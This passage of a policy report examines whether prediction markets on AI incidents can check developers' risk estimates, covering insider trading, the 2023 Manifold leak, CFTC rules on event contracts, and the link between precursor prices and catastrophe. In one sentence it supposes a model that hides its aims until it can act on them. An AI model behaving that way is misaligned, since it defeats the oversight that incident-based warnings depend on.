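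None of the insider trades on AI companies described here concerned safety. Unusual Whales' examples were about product launches and Altman's job, and the trades on his job were about who controlled OpenAI, not how dangerous its models were. This may only be because the exchanges listed few questions about safety. Of the 14 Polymarket questions sampled earlier, one was about a developer's safety decision and none was about an incident.

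That contract was on a pause in training at Anthropic in October. 24/7 Wall St. did not suggest that any insider had traded it. An employee who knew that no pause would happen that month could have sold, at 40 cents each, contracts that would probably pay nothing. A price that high suggests either that few employees did so or that few knew what the company would decide.

### A play-money leak

The closest known case to an insider trade on AI safety was on Manifold. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Ten days before publication, a user who knew about the plan opened three markets on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by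 the end of May, June or July.

Traders who knew nothing about it quickly pushed the May market from 50% to 10%. People with inside knowledge then bought, and the price recovered. The Center asked the user to delete the market, fearing that an early leak would spoil its publicity, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets.

The market gave outsiders only a vague warning. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply. Some also filled the comments with jokes, which made other traders wonder whether the high price was a prank. The day before publication, one of the site's best forecasters put the chance at 55% and bet against a May release. The market was at only 59% when the statement was published, although several traders had known the date for a week.

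### Why insiders may not correct the price

Hanson's argument depends on insiders pushing the price towards what they know. But insiders make more money if they can buy without moving the price. Macey and Enriques describe bets on the fall of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, that were placed for $38,533 at an average price of 7.4 cents and made about $485,000. The bets apparently didn't move the price significantly.

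In a subsidised market, the outcome depends on how large the subsidy is. Suppose the engineer who knows about the intrusion has $10,000 to spend and is sure that the company will confirm it before the deadline. A market scoring rule sets the price, which starts at 5 cents. The purchase raises it until

$10,000 = *b* × ln(0.95 ÷ (1 − new price))

with *b* setting the liquidity as before.

| | Small market (*b* = 10,000) | Large market (*b* = 1.44 million) |
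|---|---|---|
| Price after the purchase | 65 cents | 5.7 cents |
| Engineer's profit | about $26,000 | about $178,000 |

The engineer earns about seven times as much in the large market, but everyone else learns almost nothing from the trade. Raising that market's price to 50 cents would require about $924,000, more than most engineers could risk. A sponsor who wants to learn from insiders should therefore keep the market small, but a small market is also cheap for a developer to manipulate.

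The prospect of profit may also delay a warning. If the engineer tells a regulator first and the regulator announces the intrusion, the price will jump before the engineer can buy. Someone who plans to trade therefore has a reason to stay quiet until they have finished buying. After that, they want the company to confirm the intrusion, so trading could eventually help make it public.

Staff who expect a cover-up would trade in the opposite direction. A contract that pays only if the intrusion is publicly confirmed is worth nothing if the company keeps it secret until after the deadline. An employee who expects this can sell at 12 cents and keep the money if the secret holds. Enough of these sales would push the price down, so insiders' knowledge of a cover-up would make the developer look safer.

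### What outsiders and laboratories lose

Insiders' trades cost outsiders money and widen the bid-ask spread. Hanson tells his students that anyone who can't spot the fool at a poker table is the fool and should leave. If outsiders follow that advice, skilled traders lose the income that pays for their research. In the study of Polymarket, the general crowd supplied about 70% of the volume, and its losses funded better traders' profits. Macey and Enriques reply that an exchange has its own reasons to keep customers and can ban insiders from particular contracts if too many outsiders leave.

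Leaked secrets can do much more harm. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that these wallets won 97.2% of their bets on average and made $8 million. The win rate may exaggerate the problem. The typical wallet in this group was new, won a large bet at long odds and then cashed out. If wallets were chosen partly because they won, their win rate would be high even if some were just lucky.

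The leak doesn't depend on the exact number of insiders. Hours before the United States began bombing Iran, one of these wallets bet that the US would take military action, and two others copied the bet with $200,000 and $100,000. If speculators can spot such a bet in time to copy it, so can a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors have charged a US soldier who took part in the operation against Maduro with using classified information to make about $400,000 betting on it.

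An AI laboratory has secrets of this kind too. If a contract on the theft of a developer's model weights jumped from 3 cents to 40 before the developer had repaired its defences, other thieves might conclude that those defences had failed. The developer would probably respond by telling fewer employees about security problems, so fewer people could notice that a risk report was wrong. Macey and Enriques themselves would bar exchanges from listing contracts on events that create severe incentives to disclose confidential information, which might exclude some of the contracts most relevant to catastrophe.

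### What the law forbids

The main federal rule is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts. The rule prohibits intentional or reckless deception in connection with a trade. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, explain that the rule creates no general duty for traders to disclose what they know. Trading on inside information generally breaks it only in cases of misappropriation, where the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty of trust and confidence owed to its source. American securities law also has a "classical" theory, under which insiders who trade breach a duty to their company's shareholders. Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* notes, however, that event contracts have no shareholders.

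The engineer and an outside evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement would therefore almost certainly break the rule by trading, but a researcher who found the same weakness by testing a public model could trade. Officials who read confidential incident reports are also insiders. The Commodity Exchange Act restricts federal employees from trading on information they get through their positions, but the rules for state officials in California or New York would depend more on the duties they owe their offices.

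The rule forbids trading that betrays a confidence, and a developer that trades on its own secret betrays nobody's. It could therefore probably trade lawfully on an intrusion that its engineers may not trade on, provided that it deceived no one and did not manipulate the market. By the same reasoning, it could let its staff trade. The rule protects the developer's control over its information, not outsiders who trade against someone better informed.

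Prosecutors may also find some cases hard to win. Spagnuolo is charged with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with violating the Commodity Exchange Act, which carries up to ten. In *United States v. Chastain*, as Macey and Enriques explain, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that confidential business information counts as property under the fraud statutes only if it has commercial value to the company. A list of future products probably has such value, but the defence could argue that knowledge of an embarrassing intrusion does not. The commodities charge would remain, because it depends on the breach of duty. The CFTC can also sue, as it did in the Google case on the day the criminal charges became public, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026).

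### What exchanges and employers forbid

The exchanges' rules are stricter than the law. Kalshi and Polymarket now ban employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, Roytburg reports. Polymarket also bans trading by anyone who might hold confidential information about an event or could influence it. So a developer's permission would not be enough to let its staff trade on either exchange. Polymarket used to be more welcoming to insiders. In 2025 its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

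Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The exchange automatically blocks some insiders by comparing customers' names with public records of campaign staff. AI companies don't publish similar lists of their employees or contractors. Kalshi could ask developers for such lists, and a developer that wanted to keep its staff out of the market would have good reason to agree.

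Employers' own rules vary. Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI had recently changed its policy to ban bets based on confidential information. Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies.

These penalties deter some insiders more than others. A senior researcher with shares worth millions of dollars would be foolish to risk them for a $26,000 profit, while a contractor about to leave has much less to lose. If the rules deter mainly the best-informed people, the remaining illegal trades will come from people who know less.

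### Announcing trades in advance

*Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) suggests several compromises, one of which is to sort traders into levels by how well informed they are likely to be. A better-informed trader would have to announce each specific trade with a less informed one in advance, perhaps by an hour. Outsiders could then withdraw their offers, so they would lose much less to insiders.

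Outsiders would also learn more from each trade. Suppose the engineer announces an order for the intrusion contract, and outsiders believe that four in five such announcements reflect a real intrusion. The price should rise from 5 cents to about 80 before the order goes through. The engineer would make at most 20 cents per contract instead of 95, and the public would have the information within the hour.

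The employer would also see the announcement. It could check who had seen the evidence and probably identify the engineer, even if the exchange withheld the name. Few people would risk dismissal for a fifth of the profit. Any thief watching the market would also be warned. Announcing trades in advance removes most of the unfairness to outsiders, but it makes leaks worse.

### Waiting until the news is out

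Insiders can avoid leaks by trading only after publication. One signatory of the 2023 extinction statement waited until it appeared online and then bet, raising Manifold's price from 59% to 92% about 25 minutes before the Center for AI Safety posted the statement on Twitter. The bet did no obvious harm, but it gave the public no information that wasn't already on the Center's website.

Sealed forecasts would be more useful. Staff could submit their probabilities to an independent body, which would open them after 90 days, or once the developer had fixed any weakness they revealed. The forecasts could not help prevent an incident while they were sealed. But if staff had put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 12% while their employer's figures implied no more than 2%, a regulator would know to examine the next report more closely. This would require the developer's consent or a law overriding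 its confidentiality agreements.

### A market inside the laboratory

A developer could run its own market and send the prices to a regulator. Because the developer would authorise the trading, staff would not be misappropriating anything. They would also bet with money the developer provided rather than their own, which Hanson notes is how internal markets avoid gambling law. Lending 1,000 employees $1,000 each would cost at most $1 million. The contracts could settle on the developer's confidential incident log, so they could cover intrusions that never become public. An outside auditor would have to check the log, since staff and managers might otherwise leave incidents out.

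Companies have tried internal markets with mixed results. Hanson describes trials in which managers chose dull questions, too few people took part, or the rewards were too small for anyone to care. When enough people traded for worthwhile rewards, the prices were accurate, but sometimes only slightly more so than other forecasts. Some managers disliked even the successful markets because the markets gave too many people access to important information.

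Google ran the largest early experiment. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz analyzed it in a 2008 study, whose abstract is reproduced on Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets. They found that prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares were rising, and that new employees tended to trade optimistically. People who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so a hundred participants might provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

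If insiders were biased toward optimism, a low price would be weaker evidence that the risk is low, but a high price would be stronger evidence that it is high. If a developer's own staff priced the attack at 12 cents, against the developer's implied cap of 2%, the developer could hardly blame the gap on ignorant or hostile outsiders. The regulator should still average prices over several months, so that a rise in the company's share price doesn't make its models look safer.

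Shares also create a legal problem. Hanson warns that if every employee can see prices on a company's most important questions, every employee may become an insider under securities law. This now matters for Anthropic, whose shares trade publicly. One remedy is to hide the prices from participants, ask them for their probabilities privately, and reward them for accuracy. This would be closer to a poll than a market, but it need not be less accurate, as Atanasov and colleagues showed with adjusted team polls. Hiding the answers from managers as well would protect staff who gave unwelcome ones.

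Unless the regulator chose the participants, the developer would still do so, and could invite the sales team while leaving out the people who test its models for dangerous abilities. The regulator would need to require that everyone with access to safety evaluations be allowed to take part, and to check how many did.

### Reporting instead of trading

Someone who has seen evidence of a hidden intrusion can tell a regulator without trading. The regulator then gets documents, dates and names, which are much more useful than a price, and an attacker watching the market learns nothing. California's SB 53 already bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Extending that protection to contractors and all other staff would cover more people who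 might notice an intrusion.

Whistleblowing can also pay better than trading. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. On a $10 million penalty, that would be $1 million to $3 million, at least five times the $178,000 the engineer could make in the large subsidised market. But the agency pays only when a company has broken securities law, for example by misleading investors, and a case can take years. A similar reward for evidence that a developer had knowingly understated its risk would give staff a reason to report early, whereas a trader gains by keeping quiet while buying.

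Neither kind of protection helps much when the disagreement is over judgement. An engineer who thinks an attack is 12% likely, when the company's figures imply 2%, may have no hidden document or broken law to report, having read the same evidence as the managers and reached a different conclusion. A confidential internal forecast could record that disagreement. If many colleagues shared it, the regulator would have good reason to ask the developer how it arrived at its number.

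## Which of these contracts does the law allow?

American law would probably allow a contract on a regulator suspending an AI model, but not one on the billion-dollar cyberattack used as the main example so far. The difference comes from the Special Rule, which Congress added to US commodities law in 2010. It lets the CFTC, which regulates event contracts, ban those that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything unlawful under federal or state law. The CFTC must first find that the contract is contrary to the public interest.

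### How an exchange lists a contract

An exchange that offers event contracts to the general public has to register with the CFTC. Until 2000 it also needed the agency's approval for each new contract. Now it can certify for itself that a contract complies with the law, and list it the next business day.

An exchange may not list a contract on any subject if it is readily susceptible to manipulation, and it must enforce the terms of the contracts it lists. If the CFTC's staff doubt a certification, the agency can halt the listing while it decides whether the certification was false. The Special Rule gives the agency a further power over contracts that meet all the other requirements.

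The CFTC has used that power against contracts on elections. It banned one exchange's contracts in 2012 and Kalshi's in 2023, arguing that betting on an election was itself gaming. A federal judge overturned the Kalshi ban in September 2024, holding that what matters is the event people are trading on, and that the CFTC's reasoning would make every event contract gaming. The CFTC had meanwhile proposed an automatic ban on all contracts in the listed categories. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", and the CFTC (2026) withdrew it in February 2026.

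### The rule of December 2026

The CFTC approved Selig's replacement rule as a final rule on 4 December 2026 (release 9334-26). According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, a contract involves a listed activity under this rule only when an event in that activity determines how the contract settles.

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal it published in June, explains this test with pairs of examples. A contract on Iran starting an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait doesn't, even though a war would change the amount. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but one on whether a court will convict a fraudster doesn't, because a conviction is a lawful act.

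An exchange can't avoid the test by wording a contract vaguely. The June proposal treats a contract on a president leaving office as a contract on assassination, since killing the president would settle it. To prevent that reading, the exchange would have to list the ways of leaving that count, such as resignation or electoral defeat.

If a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC weighs the contract's value for hedging and for informing people's decisions against the risks of manipulation, disputed settlement and misuse of secrets. It also considers whether the exchange can police the contract, and no single factor is decisive.

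In its June proposal, the CFTC counts it against a contract if the only people with insight into the event may not legally trade and the relevant facts are hidden from everyone else. This could count against contracts on AI incidents, because an intrusion that a laboratory has kept secret fits that description closely. But the agency counts it in a contract's favour if a ban would just push trading to foreign venues with less supervision.

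The weighing will rarely matter for the most serious categories. In its June proposal, the CFTC described contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as "highly likely" to be against the public interest. In the final version, it expects to reach that conclusion in the "overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The proposal was almost as strict about federal crimes, but made an exception for contracts on general crime rates over long periods, which insurers and planners might use.

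The CFTC has to begin a review within 10 days of listing and finish within 90 days, unless the exchange agrees to more time. It must send the exchange its written concerns by day 15, and the exchange can answer by day 30 with changes or safeguards. Staff may make a recommendation by day 60, and the exchange can respond by day 70. If the CFTC hasn't issued an order by day 90, the contract can stay listed.

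Trading can continue while the CFTC reviews a contract. The June proposal lets the agency ask the exchange to suspend trading, but the agency concedes that the statute doesn't oblige the exchange to agree. A contract could therefore trade for about 100 days before a ban closed out everyone's positions. That would be long enough for a contract on an AI attack to produce a price, but an exchange that depends on the CFTC's goodwill has little reason to list one.

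The rule takes effect 60 days after the government publishes it in the Federal Register, so it can't take effect before February 2027. Until then, the 2011 version applies, which also covers contracts that merely relate to or refer to a listed activity.

### Five AI contracts under the test

| The contract pays if | What determines settlement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-enabled cyberattack does more than $1 billion of damage | A crime, and possibly terrorism or war | Ban |
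| Someone carries out an AI-assisted biological attack | A crime, and probably terrorism | Ban |
| A developer declares that a model has reached a capability threshold | A company's lawful statement | Outside the Special Rule, but open to manipulation |
| A regulator suspends a model | A lawful government decision | Outside the Special Rule |
| A developer files an incident report | A lawful filing | Outside the Special Rule, but hard to verify |

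The June proposal includes an example very close to the cyberattack contract. In it, a cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, attributes it to a state-sponsored or politically motivated group. The CFTC classes a contract on that event as involving terrorism. An attack by an ordinary criminal gang would still be unlawful activity, so narrowing the contract to exclude politics and war wouldn't make it permissible.

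An exchange could try to use the exception for crime rates. The FBI publishes an annual total of reported losses from internet crime ($16.6 billion for 2024), and a contract could pay if a later total passed some level. But the total had risen by about $4 billion in a year without any single attack of the kind the check is about. An extra $1 billion from such an attack could easily go unnoticed in growth that large, and the total wouldn't show how much AI had contributed.

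A more promising version would pay if CISA published a finding that an AI-enabled attack had done more than $1 billion of damage. Like the fraud conviction, the finding is a lawful official act. The CFTC might answer that the contract would pay only if the attack had happened, and that its New York example already includes an attribution by CISA. It is unclear from the June reasoning whether the contract is closer to the fraud conviction or to the New York example.

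If the CFTC accepted the CISA version, its price would still give a valid but lower minimum risk. Suppose the attack is 12% likely and CISA would publish a finding after half of such attacks. The contract is then worth 6 cents. With the same 5% chance that an attack leads to catastrophe, the minimum risk is 0.3%, half the earlier figure but still three times the 0.1% that the developer reports.

Contracts on AI systems that break into computers without anyone intending it are harder to classify. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, so intrusions like those of 2026 may not be crimes. But the June proposal covers conduct that violates common law as well as statutes, and a careless developer might be liable for negligence. The legality of the second draft contract on unauthorised entry could therefore depend on whether the CFTC treats negligence as "unlawful activity".

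The biological attack contract can't be reworded in a similar way. The CFTC worries that someone planning an attack could bet against it to create a false sense of safety, and that a payout could reward violence. It also thinks an expert who uncovers a plot should call the authorities instead of trading. An exchange could list a contract on an epidemic that kills a million people, but the contract would have to exclude deliberate releases, which are the event that matters here. Automated forecasters could still answer a question about Abaluck's example, an AI-assisted incident on that scale.

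A developer's declaration raises no such moral objection, but exchanges have a general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate, and one company decides whether and when to make the declaration. The statute also requires events of this kind to be beyond the control of the parties to the contract. An exchange would therefore need to keep the developer and its staff out of the market, or settle the contract on an outside measurement.

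A contract on the suspension of a model is the easiest to defend. In June the CFTC used new airport screening rules as an example of a government action that doesn't involve terrorism, even if fear of terrorism prompted it. It also cited regulatory decisions as a risk that businesses can't easily hedge in other markets. A company whose product runs on Claude could buy the contract as insurance against losing access.

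Filing an incident report is also lawful, but California keeps these reports confidential, so an exchange couldn't confirm that one had been filed. A contract on a developer failing to report would involve unlawful activity, because it would settle on a breach of California law. A contract on a court fining the developer for that failure would avoid this problem.

### When a contract about one company belongs to the SEC

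A contract that passes the CFTC's test can still be outside its authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has sole jurisdiction over security-based swaps, which include contracts on the value of a single company's securities. They also include contracts on an event that relates to a single issuer of securities and directly affects the issuer's financial statements, financial condition or financial obligations.

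Ordinary people may trade a security-based swap only if it is on a national securities exchange and the offering is registered with the SEC. Registration with the CFTC doesn't satisfy either condition. Individuals with more than $10 million invested face fewer restrictions, but a market limited to them would exclude nearly everyone who now forecasts AI.

The contract on a regulator's decision may therefore be less safe than it looked. At the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, a 30-day suspension of all its models would cost about $5.5 billion. It would be hard to argue that this didn't directly affect the company's financial statements. A capability declaration has a weaker effect, because the company might only have to add safeguards. Filing a report costs almost nothing, although the incident behind it may be expensive.

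Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changes less than it seems to, because the company already had private shareholders and so was already an issuer of securities. But it now publishes regular financial statements, which make an event's effect easier to demonstrate. A contract on its market value is now a contract on the price of a traded security, and the SEC's rule on disclosing material cybersecurity incidents now applies to it.

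A contract that covers several developers may still fall under the definition, which extends to events relating to the companies in a narrow index. An index of nine or fewer securities counts as narrow. A contract on the six signatories of the White House accord would probably fall under the definition, but one on any AI developer in the world probably would not. The broader contract suits a check on the industry as a whole. To compare its price with one developer's figure, a regulator would also have to estimate how much of the risk comes from that developer.

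### Identifying the traders

On 23 November 2026 the CFTC approved a separate rule on data reporting for event contracts. It applies from 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The agency also published a guidebook on the "Customer Account Reference" (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

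Better identity data would help with two of the problems in earlier sections. If a developer split its bets among many accounts to push a price down, investigators could look for common owners. If an account bought heavily before a laboratory disclosed an intrusion, investigators could check whether its owner worked there. Neither method would catch someone who trades through a friend, and the public still wouldn't learn whose trades had set a price.

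### States, Congress and offshore venues

Some states want to apply their gambling laws to the exchanges, mainly because of sports contracts, but those laws can cover much more than sports. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future contingent event outside one's control or influence, and a contract on an AI incident fits that definition.

The CFTC maintains that Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction so that national exchanges wouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. A federal appeals court supported that view in a 2026 case about Kalshi and New Jersey, but courts have split on the question (The Defiant, *US Event-Contract Rules*, 2026). To strengthen its position, the agency in October excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to add event contracts to it (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the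 Swap Definition*, 2026). The courts will decide the question, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

If the states won, AI contracts could become harder to offer even if nobody objected to them. Many states license bets on sport but offer no licence for bets on news events. An exchange might also lose the sports business that pays for its staff and surveillance.

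Some members of Congress want stricter limits. In April, eight senators asked the CFTC to prohibit contracts on elections, war, military actions, terrorism and sport outright. The DEATH BETS Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in March, would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths, leaving the CFTC no discretion. The BETS OFF Act, from Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar, is more important for AI contracts. It would ban contracts on government actions, including the one on a suspended model. It would also ban contracts on events whose outcome somebody knows or controls, which could include the one on a developer's declaration. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

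Trading that American law prohibits may continue abroad. In 2022 Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty to the CFTC for running an unregistered exchange and agreed to block American users. It has since bought a registered exchange for its US customers, but its international site still operates outside the CFTC's system. Americans can get around these blocks with software that hides their location.

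A US regulator could see the price of an offshore contract on an AI attack as easily as the price of a domestic one, but it would know much less about who had set it, because the new identity rule covers only exchanges registered with the CFTC. Citing the price in an official decision would also be embarrassing if American citizens couldn't legally trade the contract. A newspaper or campaign group could cite it without that embarrassment.

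### Britain and the European Union

British law is more permissive about the subject of a bet. The Gambling Act 2005 covers bets on the likelihood of anything occurring or not occurring, so a venue licensed by the Gambling Commission could in principle offer contracts on AI incidents. However, since 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority has banned the sale to ordinary consumers of binary options, which are investments that pay a fixed sum or nothing. A contract on an AI company's share price could fall under the ban.

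European countries restrict binary options in a similar way, following a temporary EU-wide ban in 2018. Each country also sets its own gambling law, so a venue may need separate permission in each one. France's gambling regulator examined Polymarket after a French trader placed large bets on Donald Trump in 2024, and Polymarket then blocked French users from trading. These rules would make an EU-wide market hard to build, even though the EU's code of practice asks developers to estimate their risks.

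### The Policy Analysis Market

The political objection to such markets is older than the Special Rule. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing a public market on the Middle East called the Policy Analysis Market. People would have traded small sums on quarterly measures of political stability, military activity and economic growth in eight countries. Hanson helped design it, and the organisers hoped its prices would improve on intelligence analysts' forecasts.

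On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project as betting on terrorism. Their best evidence came from the project's website, where sample contracts included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had made a trade. John Poindexter, who ran the responsible office, resigned soon afterwards.

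Hanson later studied the press coverage and found that better-informed articles tended to be more favourable. Hanson had helped design the market and was not a neutral judge, but the samples were misleading, since the market was mostly about slow-moving national statistics. This did not affect the decision, which was made within a day, before anyone had time to explain.

A government agency that sponsored contracts on AI attacks would be open to the same criticism. The agency would be safer starting with contracts on regulatory decisions and measured capabilities, and checking every example on the website as carefully as the contracts themselves. The episode offers no evidence about accuracy, since the market never opened.

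### Lawful substitutes

Play money avoids most of these laws, so Manifold can ask about a biological attack without selling an event contract. Play-money forecasts may also be good. In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money and a play-money exchange on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. But football fans follow the sport anyway, while few people would spend a week studying a laboratory's security for points. The Manifold experiment also showed how long a manipulated price can last when hardly anyone has a reason to correct it.

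Prize contests can pay for that work. Entrants put up no money of their own, so they aren't betting, and the sponsor can ask about events that an exchange couldn't list. But giving the whole prize to the most accurate forecaster encourages entrants to misreport their beliefs. Suppose 100 entrants all believe that an attack is 5% likely. If they all say 5%, each can expect a hundredth of the prize. An entrant who says 4% instead will win the whole prize if there is no attack, which is 95% likely. Others will then undercut that forecast, and the published estimates will drift towards zero. Including many questions weakens this incentive, and paying every entrant by a suitable scoring formula removes it, though at greater cost.

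A university might also be able to run a small real-money market. In 1993 the CFTC's staff allowed the University of Iowa to run one for research, with stakes of up to $500. That would buy 25,000 contracts at 2 cents each if the price didn't move, and someone who knew that the true risk was 5% could expect to make $750, which might pay for a day or two of research. However, the permission covers only what the staff have agreed to, and they would be unlikely to agree to contracts on attacks. They can also withdraw it, as they withdrew similar permission from PredictIt in 2022.

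A regulator could instead run a closed market for its own staff and other officials. American intelligence agencies ran a classified one from 2010 to 2020, and the British government opened a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. Participants could use points or prizes instead of their own money, so the market could cover attacks. They could also use confidential incident reports, which public traders never see. But the regulator would lose the knowledge of outside researchers, and a small group of officials who read the same reports may make the same mistakes. If the prices stayed secret, the public would be unable to tell whether the regulator had ignored them.

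## How much does a price on a precursor say about catastrophe?

Even a legal, active and honest market on the billion-dollar cyberattack would not give a regulator the probability that such an attack leads to catastrophe. The running example assumes 5%, but nobody has measured this probability, and informed people could defend values that differ by a factor of 100.

### Why traders can't price the catastrophe directly

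Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and anyone who bets against it takes no real risk at any price. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, having seen people call bets against extinction free points because they will be dead if they are wrong.

Contracts on somewhat smaller disasters have a milder form of the same defect. A buyer can collect only if the catastrophe happens and the buyer, the exchange and the banking system all survive it. If a catastrophe is 10% likely and winners could collect in only a fifth of the cases where it happens, a contract that pays $1 is worth 2 cents, and anyone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

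Traders could collect on a contract that defined catastrophe loosely enough. An exchange could pay out within days on an incident that only just met California's definition, but payment is doubtful for the far larger harms that Anthropic's reports address. A contract on such a catastrophe, conditional on the cyberattack, would be just as hard to collect on. A sponsor therefore can't use an exchange to get the missing probability of catastrophe given the cyberattack either.

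### The number the market can't supply

The risk of catastrophe is the sum of P(*A*) × P(*C* given *A*), for catastrophes that follow the cyberattack, and P(not *A*) × P(*C* given not *A*), for those that happen without it. A market price gives P(*A*), and subtracting it from 1 gives P(not *A*), but the two conditional probabilities must come from other sources. At a price of 12 cents, the first term depends on P(*C* given *A*) as follows.

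| P(*C* given *A*) | First term | Compared with a reported risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | About an eighth |
| 1% | 0.12% | Slightly above |
| 5% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| 10% | 1.2% | 12 times |

The same price can therefore support a developer's reported risk or contradict it. Errors in the price matter much less. Correcting the 12-cent price for favourite-longshot bias with Le's steepest slope lowered it to about 3 cents, a factor of four, while the table covers a factor of a hundred. A sponsor who spends millions on liquidity is improving the price, which is already the better known of the two numbers.

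If the chance of catastrophe without the attack is 1%, the second term is 0.88%, which is larger than the first term in the 5% row. A price on the attack has no bearing on that 1% chance.

Experience could in principle narrow the estimate of P(*C* given *A*). After 30 independent attacks that each did at least a billion dollars of damage but led to no catastrophe, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such attacks, again with no catastrophe.

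The price may not show even the direction of the risk. A rising price means a rising risk if both conditional probabilities stay fixed and an attack makes catastrophe more likely, but we can't rely on either assumption.

### How the link can fail

A catastrophe may come without any precursor. A model that had learned to hide its aims until it could act on them might cause few incidents beforehand, and an AI-assisted pathogen could kill millions of people the first time anyone released it. Low prices on incidents would then be accurate but give no warning of the catastrophe. More contracts can cover only the threats that someone has thought of. The head of Sentinel, who forecasts for a living, admits to foreseeing neither the 2023 revolt of the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin nor its abrupt end. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* concludes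 that funders should pay for rapid response to unfamiliar emergencies as well as defences against familiar ones.

Incidents can also make people safer, because they prompt repairs. Suppose a billion-dollar attack would frighten governments and developers into fixing their worst weaknesses, leaving the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% after an attack and 1% without one. At a price of 12 cents, the total risk is 0.94%. If the price doubles to 24 cents and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 0.88%, but the minimum risk calculated from the price doubles from 0.06% to 0.12%. That minimum is still valid, but a regulator who followed it would wrongly think the danger was growing.

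Nuclear power shows how large this effect can be. In 1982 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used past incidents at working reactors to estimate the risk of severe core damage, in which the fuel overheats and breaks down. *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) told licensing boards that modifications the NRC had ordered after incidents at Three Mile Island and three other plants should already be removing about 85% of that risk. Consistent with this, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–79 to 0.16 for 1980–81, although incidents worth analysing were about as common as before. The size of the fall is uncertain, with only two years of data after 1979, but counting incidents alone would have shown no improvement. P(*C* given *A*) depends heavily on whether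 AI incidents will prompt equally thorough repairs, which is unknown.

A developer under pressure from a prediction market may reduce the risks that have contracts and neglect the others. Unlike concealing incidents, this does make the traded events less likely. Suppose a company moves a third of its security staff from preventing theft of its model weights to preventing misuse of its models in cyberattacks. The price of a contract on such an attack falls from 12 cents to 4, and the risk of catastrophe by that route falls from 0.6% to 0.2%. But the risk of catastrophe from stolen weights rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. If the two routes don't overlap, the total risk falls by only a ninth, even though the price fell by two thirds. A sponsor could discourage this by drawing its contracts at random from a long list after the developer has settled its security budget.

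Attackers may switch methods even if the developer neglects no risk. The Sentinel essay describes a world that expects AI to be most dangerous in the hands of people making biological weapons, and invests so much in stopping them that an attacker chooses another method. The price on a biological attack would then rightly fall, but the attacker's overall chance of success would barely change. Attackers can also read the list of contracts to see which methods are missing.

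### How the nuclear regulator links incidents to accidents

Nuclear power offers the strongest precedent of any industry for estimating the risk of a catastrophe from a precursor. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close each serious failure at an American reactor came to damaging the core. The programme is still running, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June.

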